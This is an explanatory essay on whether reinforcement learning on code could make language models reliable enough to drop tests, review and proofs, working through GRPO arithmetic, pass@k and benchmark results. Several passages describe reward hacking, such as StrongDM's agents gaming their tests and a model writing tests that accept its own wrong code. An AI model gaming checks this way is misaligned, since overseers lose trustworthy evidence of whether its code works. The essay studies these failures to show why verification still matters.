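# Whether reinforcement learning could make language models reliable enough to drop external verification of generated code

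## What external verification of code is, and the argument for dropping it

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write computer programs. Programmers usually check those programs by running tests, reading the code or, in a few demanding fields, having a machine prove it correct. These checks are called external verification because their results don't come from the model that wrote the code. Over the past two years or so, developers have also trained their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for code that passes such checks, and the models have become far better at programming. Some engineers now think that enough of this training would make the code right so often that nobody would need to check it after generation. Other researchers hold that no amount of training would remove the need for checks. Still others expect the checks to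 stay, with machines doing what people do now.

### How a language model writes code

A language model works on tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for short pieces of text. In *How coding agents work*, the developer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which becomes six tokens. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around it picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model generates code the same way, and nothing in this procedure runs the program or checks it against the request. Because the draw is random, the same request can produce a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

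Take a request for a Python function that returns the square of a whole number. Aakanksha Chowdhery (2025), in *RL for Autonomous Coding*, a talk on training models to program, compares two candidates:

```python
def square_a(x):
    return x * 2

def square_b(x):
    return x * x
```

Only `square_b` is right. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt passes the check, so a model that passes on a fifth of its attempts has a pass@1 of 0.2. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. If the attempts are independent, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is pass@1, so ten attempts at 0.2 give about 0.89. That figure is useful only to someone who can pick out a passing attempt from the ten.

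Most programming with these models now goes through a coding agent, which is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it submits a result. The surrounding software, called the harness, lists the available tools in the prompt. When the model outputs a tool request in the agreed format, the harness runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. For example, an agent working on `square_a` can run it on 3, get 6 instead of 9, and rewrite the function.

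### What a passing verdict is worth

A verifier is anything that judges whether a piece of code is correct, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a trained model or a person. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The single test "2 gives 4" accepts both functions above, so `square_a` is a false positive, meaning wrong code that a verifier accepts. Chowdhery's suite also tests 0, 3 and −3, and it rejects `square_a`. But a function that stored those four answers and returned zero for every other input would still pass. A model that learned to write such functions in training would be reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure.

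A formal proof is a machine-checked demonstration that a program meets its formal specification for every input. A specification states what the program must do, either in plain language or in a formal language that a machine can check. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) describes how this works in Verus, a proof tool for the programming language Rust. The programmer supplies the code, preconditions (what must hold of the input), postconditions (what must then hold of the output) and hints that guide the checker. For the squaring function, the postcondition is that the result equals x times x. A precondition must also bound x, because the square of 46,341 no longer fits in a 32-bit signed integer.

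A proof checker is the usual example of a sound verifier, one that never accepts code that breaks the stated requirement. If the user needs a function to reject negative room lengths but the stated requirement doesn't mention them, the checker can still accept code that allows them.

A human reviewer can notice that kind of mistake, because a person can ask what the function is for. Reviewers also miss things, so their approval is no guarantee. But review has other purposes too. The engineer Addy Osmani asks for a human threat review and a pass with a security tool whenever AI-written code touches logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input. Osmani also says review is how a team comes to understand its own system, and describes how the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated contribution that nobody had the capacity to review.

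Users ultimately care about reliability, the probability that code accepted without further checking does what the user needs on the tasks that come up in actual use. Pass@1 on a benchmark is a proxy for reliability that substitutes the benchmark's tests for the user's needs and its tasks for the user's work.

The intuition behind dropping checks is that they add less as models become more reliable. Suppose a share p of a model's programs is correct, and a check accepts all of those plus a share f of the wrong ones. The correct share among accepted programs is then p / (p + (1 − p)f). With p at 90% and f at 10%, the check raises the correct share to 98.9%. With p at 99.9%, the same check raises it to 99.99%, so the gain falls from almost nine percentage points to less than a tenth of one. The check still rejects about nine in ten wrong programs in both cases, which matters if a single error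 can do serious harm.

### Where the verifier acts

A verifier can check code during training, while the agent is working, or when someone decides whether to accept the result. People who say that models "no longer need checking" are often referring to different stages.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a training method in which a model produces attempts, an automatic check scores them, and an update makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called RLVR the new major stage of model training in a review of 2025 excerpted by Willison (2025). The argument for dropping external verification relies on this check during training.

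A verifier gives an agent feedback while it works. If the compiler rejects a line or a test fails, the agent tries again. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as writing that the company trains the models for Codex, its coding agent, inside the harness, so that "iterative verification" is part of how they learn to operate. An agent that runs a compiler or a project's existing tests is relying on an external check even when no person is watching. Running tests that the agent wrote itself, however, is a form of self-verification, in which a model judges its own code, by reasoning about it or by writing and running its own tests. The interpreter executes these tests correctly, but the expected answers come from the same model as the code. A model that takes "square" to mean "double" will write a test that expects 3 to give 6, and its incorrect code will pass.

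At acceptance, a verifier decides whether the finished code goes into use. This is the check whose future is in dispute.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) contains the best early evidence that training can replace work done at a later stage. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI built o1-ioi, a system that relied on a hand-designed selection procedure. The model wrote 10,000 candidate solutions for each subtask. The procedure grouped them by their outputs on model-written test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 solutions per problem. The system scored 213 points out of 600; 50 random submissions would have averaged 156. OpenAI then ran o3, a model trained with more reinforcement learning, on the same problems without that procedure. OpenAI sampled 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had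 spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

More training had made the elaborate selection stage unnecessary, but o3 now did much of the checking that OpenAI's pipeline had done before. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program, slow but simple, and compared its outputs with those of the fast one. The olympiad's tests still judged every submission. Builders also still find uses for added stages. More recently, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) trains a model by reinforcement learning and then puts it in a closed loop of iterative refinement at the time of use.

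### Three versions of the thesis

The mildest version would drop human review and keep automatic checks. Some teams already do this. Justin McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026) describes a three-person team at the software company StrongDM whose rules include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The team first relied on ordinary tests, found its agents gaming them, and moved to what it calls scenarios: descriptions of a user's whole interaction with the product, often stored outside the codebase, where the agents cannot rewrite them. The team runs the software through thousands of scenarios an hour, against replicas of services such as Slack and Jira, and measures the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user. Humans no longer review the code, but the amount of verification has increased. A language model does much of the judging, so how external the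 check is depends on whether that model is different from the one that wrote the code. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a similar arrangement, in which agents do almost all of the reviewing of proposed changes and human review is optional.

Steve Troughton-Smith, an app developer, defends this version with the analogy that programmers do not audit the output of their compilers, and says manual review of model-written code "will fall by the wayside too". Manton Reece, who quotes the remark in *Read the code* (2026), answers that compilers are deterministic. Determinism seems to be the smaller part of the difference, since a developer can make a language model repeatable by always taking the most probable token, and it will then repeat its mistakes. A compiler also has a precise definition of what its output must do for every valid input, which an English prompt lacks. Stanford Law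 School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises a different objection to StrongDM's practice. No human reviewed the code, wrote the tests or built the replicas, while existing legal frameworks "assume someone, somewhere, looked at the work". Better models do not resolve this objection, because it concerns who is liable and not how often the code fails.

A stronger version would drop tests as well as review. The compiler would still run, and the agent might still try out its code while writing it, but no test suite or person would check the finished product. "Vibe coding", Karpathy's name for building software by prompting without much regard for the code, comes close to this. In a March 2025 comment that Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy said he rarely vibe coded fully and "more often" still looked at the code. Agents have improved a great deal since then,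 but in a June 2026 post that Willison (2026) collects, Karpathy included a test suite ten times larger in his list of what cheap software makes possible.

The strongest version of the proposal would drop every check and use the model's code exactly as sampled, with no compiler feedback or trial run. This is not strictly possible in a language like Rust, because the compiler that produces the runnable program also rejects many faulty ones. McCarthy's team and OpenAI's engineers stop far short of this version, but it is still useful as the limiting case, in which all the reliability has to come from training.

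### The argument in five premises

The optimism rests on a claim about what AI can be trained to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei notes that many tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei defines verifiability by five criteria: people agree on what a good solution is; a check takes seconds; many checks can run at once; the verdict closely tracks real quality ("low noise"); and solutions can be ranked by degree. Code does well on these criteria once somebody has written tests with ample coverage. Writing the tests takes work up front but makes each later check quick. Karpathy, in a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, frames the claim in terms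 of whether a model can practise a task. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that there can be many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one.

Neither Wei nor Karpathy concludes from this that anyone should stop checking. Getting from "trainable" to "needs no check" requires further premises. Chowdhery supplies the link by describing reinforcement learning as a way to move some of the burden from the time of use into training. Instead of sampling many programs and searching for the rare good one, developers train the model to produce good ones often. Taken to its conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

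1. Training keeps lowering the rate at which the model writes wrong code.
2. Random error in long outputs sets no floor that matters. A program may take many thousands of sampled tokens, and small chances of error at each one must not add up to a large chance of failure.
3. The check used in training rewards what users want, so that a model which satisfies the check also satisfies them.
4. The gains carry over from training tasks to real work, with its large codebases, vague requests and unfamiliar tools.
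5. The errors that remain are either caught by the model itself or cost less than checking would, and somebody can know this to be so.

If all five premises hold, an acceptance check is no longer worth running and can be dropped. Only the strongest version of the thesis needs every premise in full. A team that drops human review but keeps strong automatic tests, for example, can tolerate a fairly high error rate, provided that the tests catch most of the errors. But it depends heavily on premise 3, or on a similar premise about its acceptance tests, because no human reviewer is there to notice if the tests measure the wrong thing.

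The last clause of premise 5 matters because a team learns how often a model's code fails by checking at least a sample of it. Even a successful case for dropping checks would therefore rest on a good deal of past verification. Wei's conditions raise another problem. Training works best on tasks where a check takes seconds and runs in parallel, but dropping acceptance checks on those tasks would save the least effort. It would save the most where checking is slow and needs human judgment, and the training signal is weakest there.

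### A better generator that still needs a verifier

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University accepts much of this account of training but rejects the conclusion. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, describe the new "reasoning" models as products of a generate-and-test loop. The model guesses, a verifier picks out the guesses that reach a correct answer, and further training on those guesses serves to "partially compile the verification signal into generation". The word "partially" matters because, they argue, a model trained on problems of a certain size quickly loses its ability to make good guesses as the problems grow. They conclude that reasoning models are better generators, since a larger share of their guesses are correct, but that a sound verifier should still check those guesses.

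The design they recommend predates the reasoning models. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loop in which a language model generates candidate solutions to a problem and a bank of critics evaluates them. Hard critics check correctness, and soft critics, which may be language models, judge style. If any hard critic finds a fault, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again. The loop returns a candidate only when it passes every hard critic, so soundness comes entirely from the critics, while the model determines how often the loop finds a solution.

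Their evidence comes from automated planning, the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Blocksworld, a standard test, involves restacking blocks into a given arrangement. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave 600 problems of three to five blocks to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of them, while the best earlier model solved 62.6%. Its score fell to 52.8% when the researchers renamed the actions and objects, and to 37.3% when they used random strings as the names. A conventional planning program solved all the problems in about a tenth of a second each. When the researchers made 100 problems impossible, o1-preview recognised 27 as impossible and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54.

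They then placed o1-preview in a loop with a verifier, for at most ten rounds, on harder problems:

| Test set | o1-preview alone | o1-preview with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps | 23.6% | 98.2% |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 12.7% | 43.6% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 64% | 94% |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% |
| Trip planning, 10 cities | 4% | 15.5% |

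These numbers no longer reflect what models can do. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new and much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks, and tested models on them without tools. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the strongest conventional planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. The unqualified claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds, and how quickly it was overturned counts in favour of premise 1.

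The claim about guarantees has held up better because it never depended on the success rate. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a language model, unlike a classical planner, does not guarantee that its plans are valid. They checked every plan with a sound validation program and discarded those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 problems unsolved, and without the validator a user would have had no reliable way to tell a bad plan from a good one.

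Kambhampati and colleagues say that automated programming already follows the LLM-Modulo pattern, and they list unit tests among the hard critics. But unit tests are not sound, as `square_a` and the input 2 show, so the lesson needs some care when applied to software. For most code, the choice is between a fallible model alone and the same model followed by a fallible check. The check helps only as far as it catches errors the model still makes. The earlier arithmetic held f, the share of wrong programs that slip through, constant as the model improved. But training against a test suite tends to remove the errors that suite can detect and leave the rest, so f may rise as p does. Running similar tests again at acceptance would then catch fewer and fewer errors, and that decline would be poor evidence that the code had become correct.

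## How reinforcement learning on code works and how far it lowers error rates

Premise 1 is that training keeps lowering the rate at which a model writes wrong code. Published training runs leave little doubt that reinforcement learning lowers this rate. It is harder to show that it keeps doing so once errors are rare, partly because the standard method relies on comparing attempts that pass with attempts that fail, and failures become scarce as the model improves.

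### From unit tests to rewards

Researchers were rewarding models for passing tests years before reasoning models appeared. *CodeRL* (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write programs, basing the reward on the results of unit tests, which are small tests of individual pieces of code. A second network, called a critic, predicted errors so that the model also got feedback partway through a program.

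In *RLEF* (2024), by Gehring and colleagues, the model writes a solution to a contest problem, receives error messages and test results, and revises its solution. The reward is 1 if the final version passes held-out tests and 0 otherwise. Developers now train coding agents in much the same way, but with a whole codebase instead of a contest problem.

The method became widely known through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained the first variant, R1-Zero, without the usual stage of imitating worked examples. Its rewards came from fixed rules, such as comparing an answer with the known correct answer or running the code. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge because a model under heavy training might learn to exploit it, a form of reward hacking.

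DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). This kind of training compares each attempt's score with how well the model usually does on that problem. Older methods trained a separate model, called a critic, to estimate the usual score. GRPO instead uses the average score of several attempts at the same problem, so training takes much less compute.

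### One training step

Take the squaring function again. The training system samples a group of eight programs from the current model, runs each one against the tests, and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. Suppose two programs return `x * x` and pass, while six return `x * 2` and fail. The system then computes an advantage for each program, which is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

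advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The average is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing program therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing program gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

Finally, the system updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine its token probabilities. The update makes the tokens in the two passing programs more likely and those in the six failing ones less likely, in proportion to the advantages. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set limit, often about 20%, in one step. The system then repeats the procedure with the updated model and other problems.

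Every token of a failed program gets the same −0.58, including the correct function header, so the calculation doesn't identify the faulty line. But the header appears in both passing and failing programs, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out, while `* 2` appears only in failing programs and becomes less likely.

The size of each push depends on how many attempts pass:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
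|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

### Why the signal fades

When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as q^G + (1 − q)^G, where q is the chance that one attempt passes and G is the group size. For groups of eight, this probability is 43% when q is 10% and 66% when q is 5%.

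The formula is symmetrical, so the same thing happens when most programs succeed. At 90% success, about 57% of groups of eight contain at least one failure the model can learn from. That share falls to 7.7% at 99% success and 0.8% at 99.9%. A lone failure still gets a strong push of −2.65, but a model at 99.9% writes about a thousand programs for each failure.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) measured the effect in an ordinary GRPO run on mathematics problems, with groups of eight attempts. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.77% produced groups in which every attempt had the same reward. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run. These figures include both groups that all passed and groups that all failed, so they don't isolate the effect of success, but they show that more than half of training steps can yield no reward signal well before a model is reliable.

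Larger groups are only a limited remedy. At 99.9% success, a group of 64 contains at least one failure about 6.2% of the time, but it requires generating eight times as many programs as a group of eight, so the number of failures per program stays the same. A lone failure does carry more weight in a larger group. Its advantage among G attempts is −√(G − 1), which is about −7.9 in a group of 64 and −31.6 in a group of 1,000.

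Giving a failure extra weight helps only if the failure is real. If the tests wrongly reject one correct program in a thousand, because of a timeout for example, a model that writes correct programs 99.9% of the time will have about as many false failures as real ones, and training penalizes both equally. Mehta and colleagues discard any group in which the infrastructure aborted an attempt, such as when a container (the isolated environment that runs the code) crashed. This removes only the crashes that the system detects.

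### Finding more failures to learn from

Training on problems a model already finds easy improves it little, so most developers give it harder ones. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), GRPO on DeepCoder, a widely used set of programming problems, greatly improved Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models but barely improved the newer Qwen 3 models, for which the problems were already fairly easy. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes running the untrained model on every task first and discarding the tasks that are too easy or too hard. Cursor, the company behind a popular AI code editor, samples harder tasks more often late in training, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It judges difficulty by how many turns and how much reasoning the model's attempts take.

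Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, go further and stop training on a problem once the model's pass rate on it reaches 90%. This makes sense for raising the average score with a given amount of computing, but a team hoping to drop its checks would want more intensive training on each problem from about that point. Training on harder tasks may well reduce a model's errors on easy ones. Showing this would require measuring pass rates on individual tasks, because a benchmark average can rise by ten points without any task moving from 90% to 99.9%.

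Partial credit helps with the hard tasks. Mehta and colleagues reward an attempt with the fraction of requested checks it passes, so passing 3 out of 12 earns 0.25. In their tasks that change an existing codebase, the reward drops to zero if any test of existing behaviour fails, which discourages the model from breaking old features to add new ones. With partial credit, the rewards can distinguish better attempts from worse ones even when no attempt in a group completes the task. But when all eight attempts pass everything, they all score 1 and the group still provides no training signal.

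Other methods target rare failures directly. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) takes problems that the model nearly always solves, collects its occasional failed attempts, and has it continue from their opening steps. Starting from a bad opening makes failure more common, so groups of attempts again contain both successes and failures. The gains matched those from training on problems of medium difficulty. However, collecting the failures takes considerable extra compute, and more as they become rarer. The trained model may also be slightly more likely to abandon reasoning that was correct so far.

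In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generate half of each group of attempts in the normal way and the other half by choosing evenly among high-probability tokens, which makes the attempts more varied. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH, a mathematics dataset, where its error rate fell from 13.6% with ordinary GRPO to 9.2% with the varied sampling. On AIME 2025, a much harder competition, pass@1 rose from 26.6% to 41.7%. So a model can still learn from a training set that seems exhausted. They leave code to future work, and an error rate of 9.2% is still about ninety times the 0.1% in the earlier arithmetic.

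### How far error rates have fallen

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours of computing to find out how success grows with the length of training. On mathematics problems held out from training, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate before training, C is the amount of computing, C_mid is the amount needed for half of the total gain, B sets how steep the curve is, and A is the highest pass rate the curve approaches. A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the second half. The predictions were also accurate when training combined mathematics and code.

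Late in training, the remaining gap to the ceiling, A, shrinks roughly in proportion to (C_mid / C)^B, where C is the compute used. If B is 1, closing 90% of that gap takes ten times as much compute. The ceiling itself may be well below 100%. For the best recipe, on a model with eight billion parameters, A was 0.61, so 39% of attempts would fail however long training continued.

That number depends on how hard the problems were. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Premise 1 therefore looks doubtful for a single run on a fixed model and dataset, where returns diminish towards a limit, but much more plausible across successive generations of models, methods and training tasks.

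The results on code fit this picture. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which also built the training tasks. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,000 tasks that change real codebases and 700 that produce something in a command-line environment. One pass through these 1,700 tasks improved the model on all six outside benchmarks that they tried. Restated as failure rates for a single attempt, their results are:

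| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | fixing issues in real codebases | 39.9% | 35.2% | 12% |
| DeepSWE | adding features to real codebases | 69.0% | 56.6% | 18% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | command-line work | 32.6% | 18.0% | 45% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | harder command-line work | 98.6% | 87.9% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 100% | 92.4% | 8% |
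| SWE-Marathon | building whole systems over several hours | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21% |

The training tasks predate four of these benchmarks, so the gains do not come simply from training on the test tasks. But some of the gains were measured on very few tasks. On SWE-Marathon, the model went from solving 1 of 20 tasks to solving 5.

Even the best of these gains is modest compared with what dropping a check would require. The failure rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell from 32.6% to 18%, a reduction of about 45%. Reaching 0.1% would take about nine more rounds of training, each removing the same share of the remaining failures. Later rounds may remove a smaller share because the training signal fades.

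In the researchers' own DeepSWE run, the original model's median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one case it built nearly everything a 20-item specification asked for but wrote two functions at the wrong level of the program, so 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model put those functions in the right place. Errors like this, where the model can do each part of the task but loses track of one, are good candidates for further training.

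Other groups report gains of similar size. In *SWE-Universe*, a Qwen3 model improved from about 32% to 42% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repair tasks in several programming languages. *CodeMidas* (2026) reports a rise from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE. On the project's own validation tasks, the pass rate rose from 35.0% to 44.7%. Most of that gain came by step 40, and the rate then stayed eight to ten points above its starting value, so returns diminished within a single run.

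Reinforcement learning does not always beat the simpler method of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples. *LUMOS* (2026) found no clear advantage for reinforcement learning on HumanEval and MBPP, two older benchmarks of short Python functions.

Some of the improvement also comes from models doing more work on each task when they are used. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports that the average number of agent turns per task grew from 50 to 130 during training. The CodeMidas runs also grew longer. Gains of this kind give little support to the strongest version of the thesis, that the first program sampled will be correct. Longer runs are not inevitable, though, since Kimi's median DeepSWE run shrank from 150 steps to 98 as its success rate rose.

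### What o3 no longer needed

The best training evidence for the thesis is still OpenAI's comparison of o1-ioi with o3, which did better on the 2024 informatics olympiad without o1-ioi's elaborate selection procedure. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also reports results from simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, which help separate the effect of training from that of selection.

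| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with more reinforcement learning on code | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, with no hand-built selection | 2724 | 99.8th |

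Checking programs raised o1-ioi's rating more than extra training did. Further reinforcement learning added 134 points to o1's rating. Discarding programs that failed each problem's example tests added another 285, and the rest of the selection procedure added 122. The later model o3, which had far more training, scored 510 points higher than o1-ioi did with the full procedure.

OpenAI's engineers used several checks with o1-ioi that o3 did not need. For each olympiad subtask, they had o1-ioi write generators for 256 random test inputs and validators to confirm that the inputs were legal, and they kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it. A learned scoring function helped rank the groups of matching programs, along with penalties that the engineers had tuned on past olympiads.

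o3's programs still went through other checks. The model ran them on the public tests and compared them with slow versions it had written itself. OpenAI also still had to narrow its samples to 50 submissions, though it used only a crude rule to do so.

The official judge also remained in place. The olympiad credits a contestant with the best score on each subtask over all submissions, so o3's score of 395.64 reflects the best of 50 attempts, selected by a reliable external verifier. A user who ran one o3 program without a judge could expect to do worse. Even with the judge's help, o3 missed about a third of the 600 points.

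In the same paper, OpenAI let o1-ioi submit all 10,000 of its programs per problem, with no selection, and it scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. The older model had therefore already written gold-medal programs, but its selection procedure had failed to find many of them. o3 reached the same level in 50 submissions. At least part of the improvement from training, then, came from making good programs common enough to appear in a small sample.

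Sampling and selection can still substitute for some of that training. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They generated a large number of candidate solutions and selected among them with a procedure much like o1-ioi's.

### New ability or better odds

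The o1-ioi result raises the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to write programs it could not write before, or only helps it find in fewer attempts programs it would eventually have produced anyway. In the second case, training raises pass@1 towards pass@k but cannot raise pass@k itself.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued for the second possibility. It compared trained models with the original models they were trained from, giving both up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

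They found the same pattern in code. One of the models they tested was CodeR1-Zero, a Qwen2.5 model trained for 832 steps on 12,000 contest problems. In a range of about fifty problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems, the original model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 20. The trained model solved one problem that the original never solved, but it never solved four that the original did.

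Their mathematics experiments followed the two pass rates through a single run, on problems used in training and on others held out from it:

| | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Step 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Step 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
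| Step 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems and 3.2 points on other problems, while pass@256 gradually fell on both. Continued training mostly improved performance on problems the model had already trained on.

This may happen because GRPO rarely samples a success on the hardest problems. If the original model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, only about 3% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. The model learns nothing about that problem from the other 97%, while updates from easier problems keep changing its weights. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a general version of the trade-off. It treats a model as a mixture of strategies and shows that when these are specialised enough, each working best on its own share of problems, any update that raises average pass@1 lowers the success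 rate on some problem. But if one strategy works at least as well as the others on every problem, the model can shift towards it without lowering its success rate on any of them. Software engineering may have such strategies. For example, rereading the request before submitting would help on almost any task.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, rechecked the evidence with better statistics. Of nine public models tested at ordinary length limits, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and it did not survive correction for the number of comparisons. The limit on response length mattered a great deal, because original models often run on until they are cut off and score zero. On 1,060 new mathematics problems with a generous limit, two models of 1.5 billion parameters crossed over between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two models of seven billion parameters showed no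 statistically supported loss at up to 128 attempts.

Yang also tested the two small models on 542 Python problems. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, reinforcement learning improved pass@1, and the results did not support a crossover. With a limit of 2,000, both trained models did worse than the original at every number of attempts because the limit cut off more of their answers. The measured effect of reinforcement learning can therefore depend on the token limit, so a single pass@k chart is not enough to judge it.

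Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models had not trained for long enough or on the right sequence of problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on a planned progression of mathematics problems often raises pass@k at both small and large k. Prolonged training has a more mixed record. Its best-known product, ProRL, is one of Yang's two small models. On the new problems, ProRL gained 11.4 points with one attempt but was still 2.1 points behind its starting model with 128 attempts.

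For coding agents, the recent results mostly favour new ability, or at least fail to show a trade-off. Cursor's team found that Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose throughout training. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained an open model with 30 billion parameters, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct repairs and tests able to expose wrong ones. On 270 held-out issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from real Python projects, the results were:

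| | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 46.7% |
| After training on examples | 35.2% | 51.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 60.7% |

The second column shows that training also raised pass@8, so it did more than move pass@1 towards a fixed pass@8. But eight attempts is a small number. Yue and colleagues saw original models catch up after tens or hundreds, and the original model here might also reach 60.7% with that many. Kimi went from solving none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 to solving five, but each task got only one attempt, so the original model might also have solved those five with more attempts. Few teams would pay for hundreds of long agent runs on one bug, though, and training helps at the numbers of attempts they can afford.

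### What each answer means for reliability

A user who stops checking generated code accepts the model's first answer, so pass@1 is the relevant measure. A drop in pass@k at high k, even if real, would mainly hurt users who keep checking.

If reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can do, however, the original model's pass@k at large k is a ceiling on pass@1. In Yue and colleagues' run, that ceiling was about 67% on the training problems, so even perfect training would have left about a third of the answers wrong. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the original model's pass@256 was 96.2%. Training raised pass@1 from 34.5% to 76.3%, which was still about twenty points below the ceiling.

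Sharpening alone might then be enough for routine code, where a strong model almost always finds a correct program within a few hundred attempts, but not for tasks the model never solves. On those tasks, a check cannot supply a correct program, but it can stop a wrong one from being used. If training adds new ability, as the agent results suggest, it also raises the ceiling, which has so far risen with each generation of underlying models too. Neither side of the dispute rules out a pass@1 of 99.9% on some well-defined class of tasks, but none of the results comes close to demonstrating it on realistic software work.

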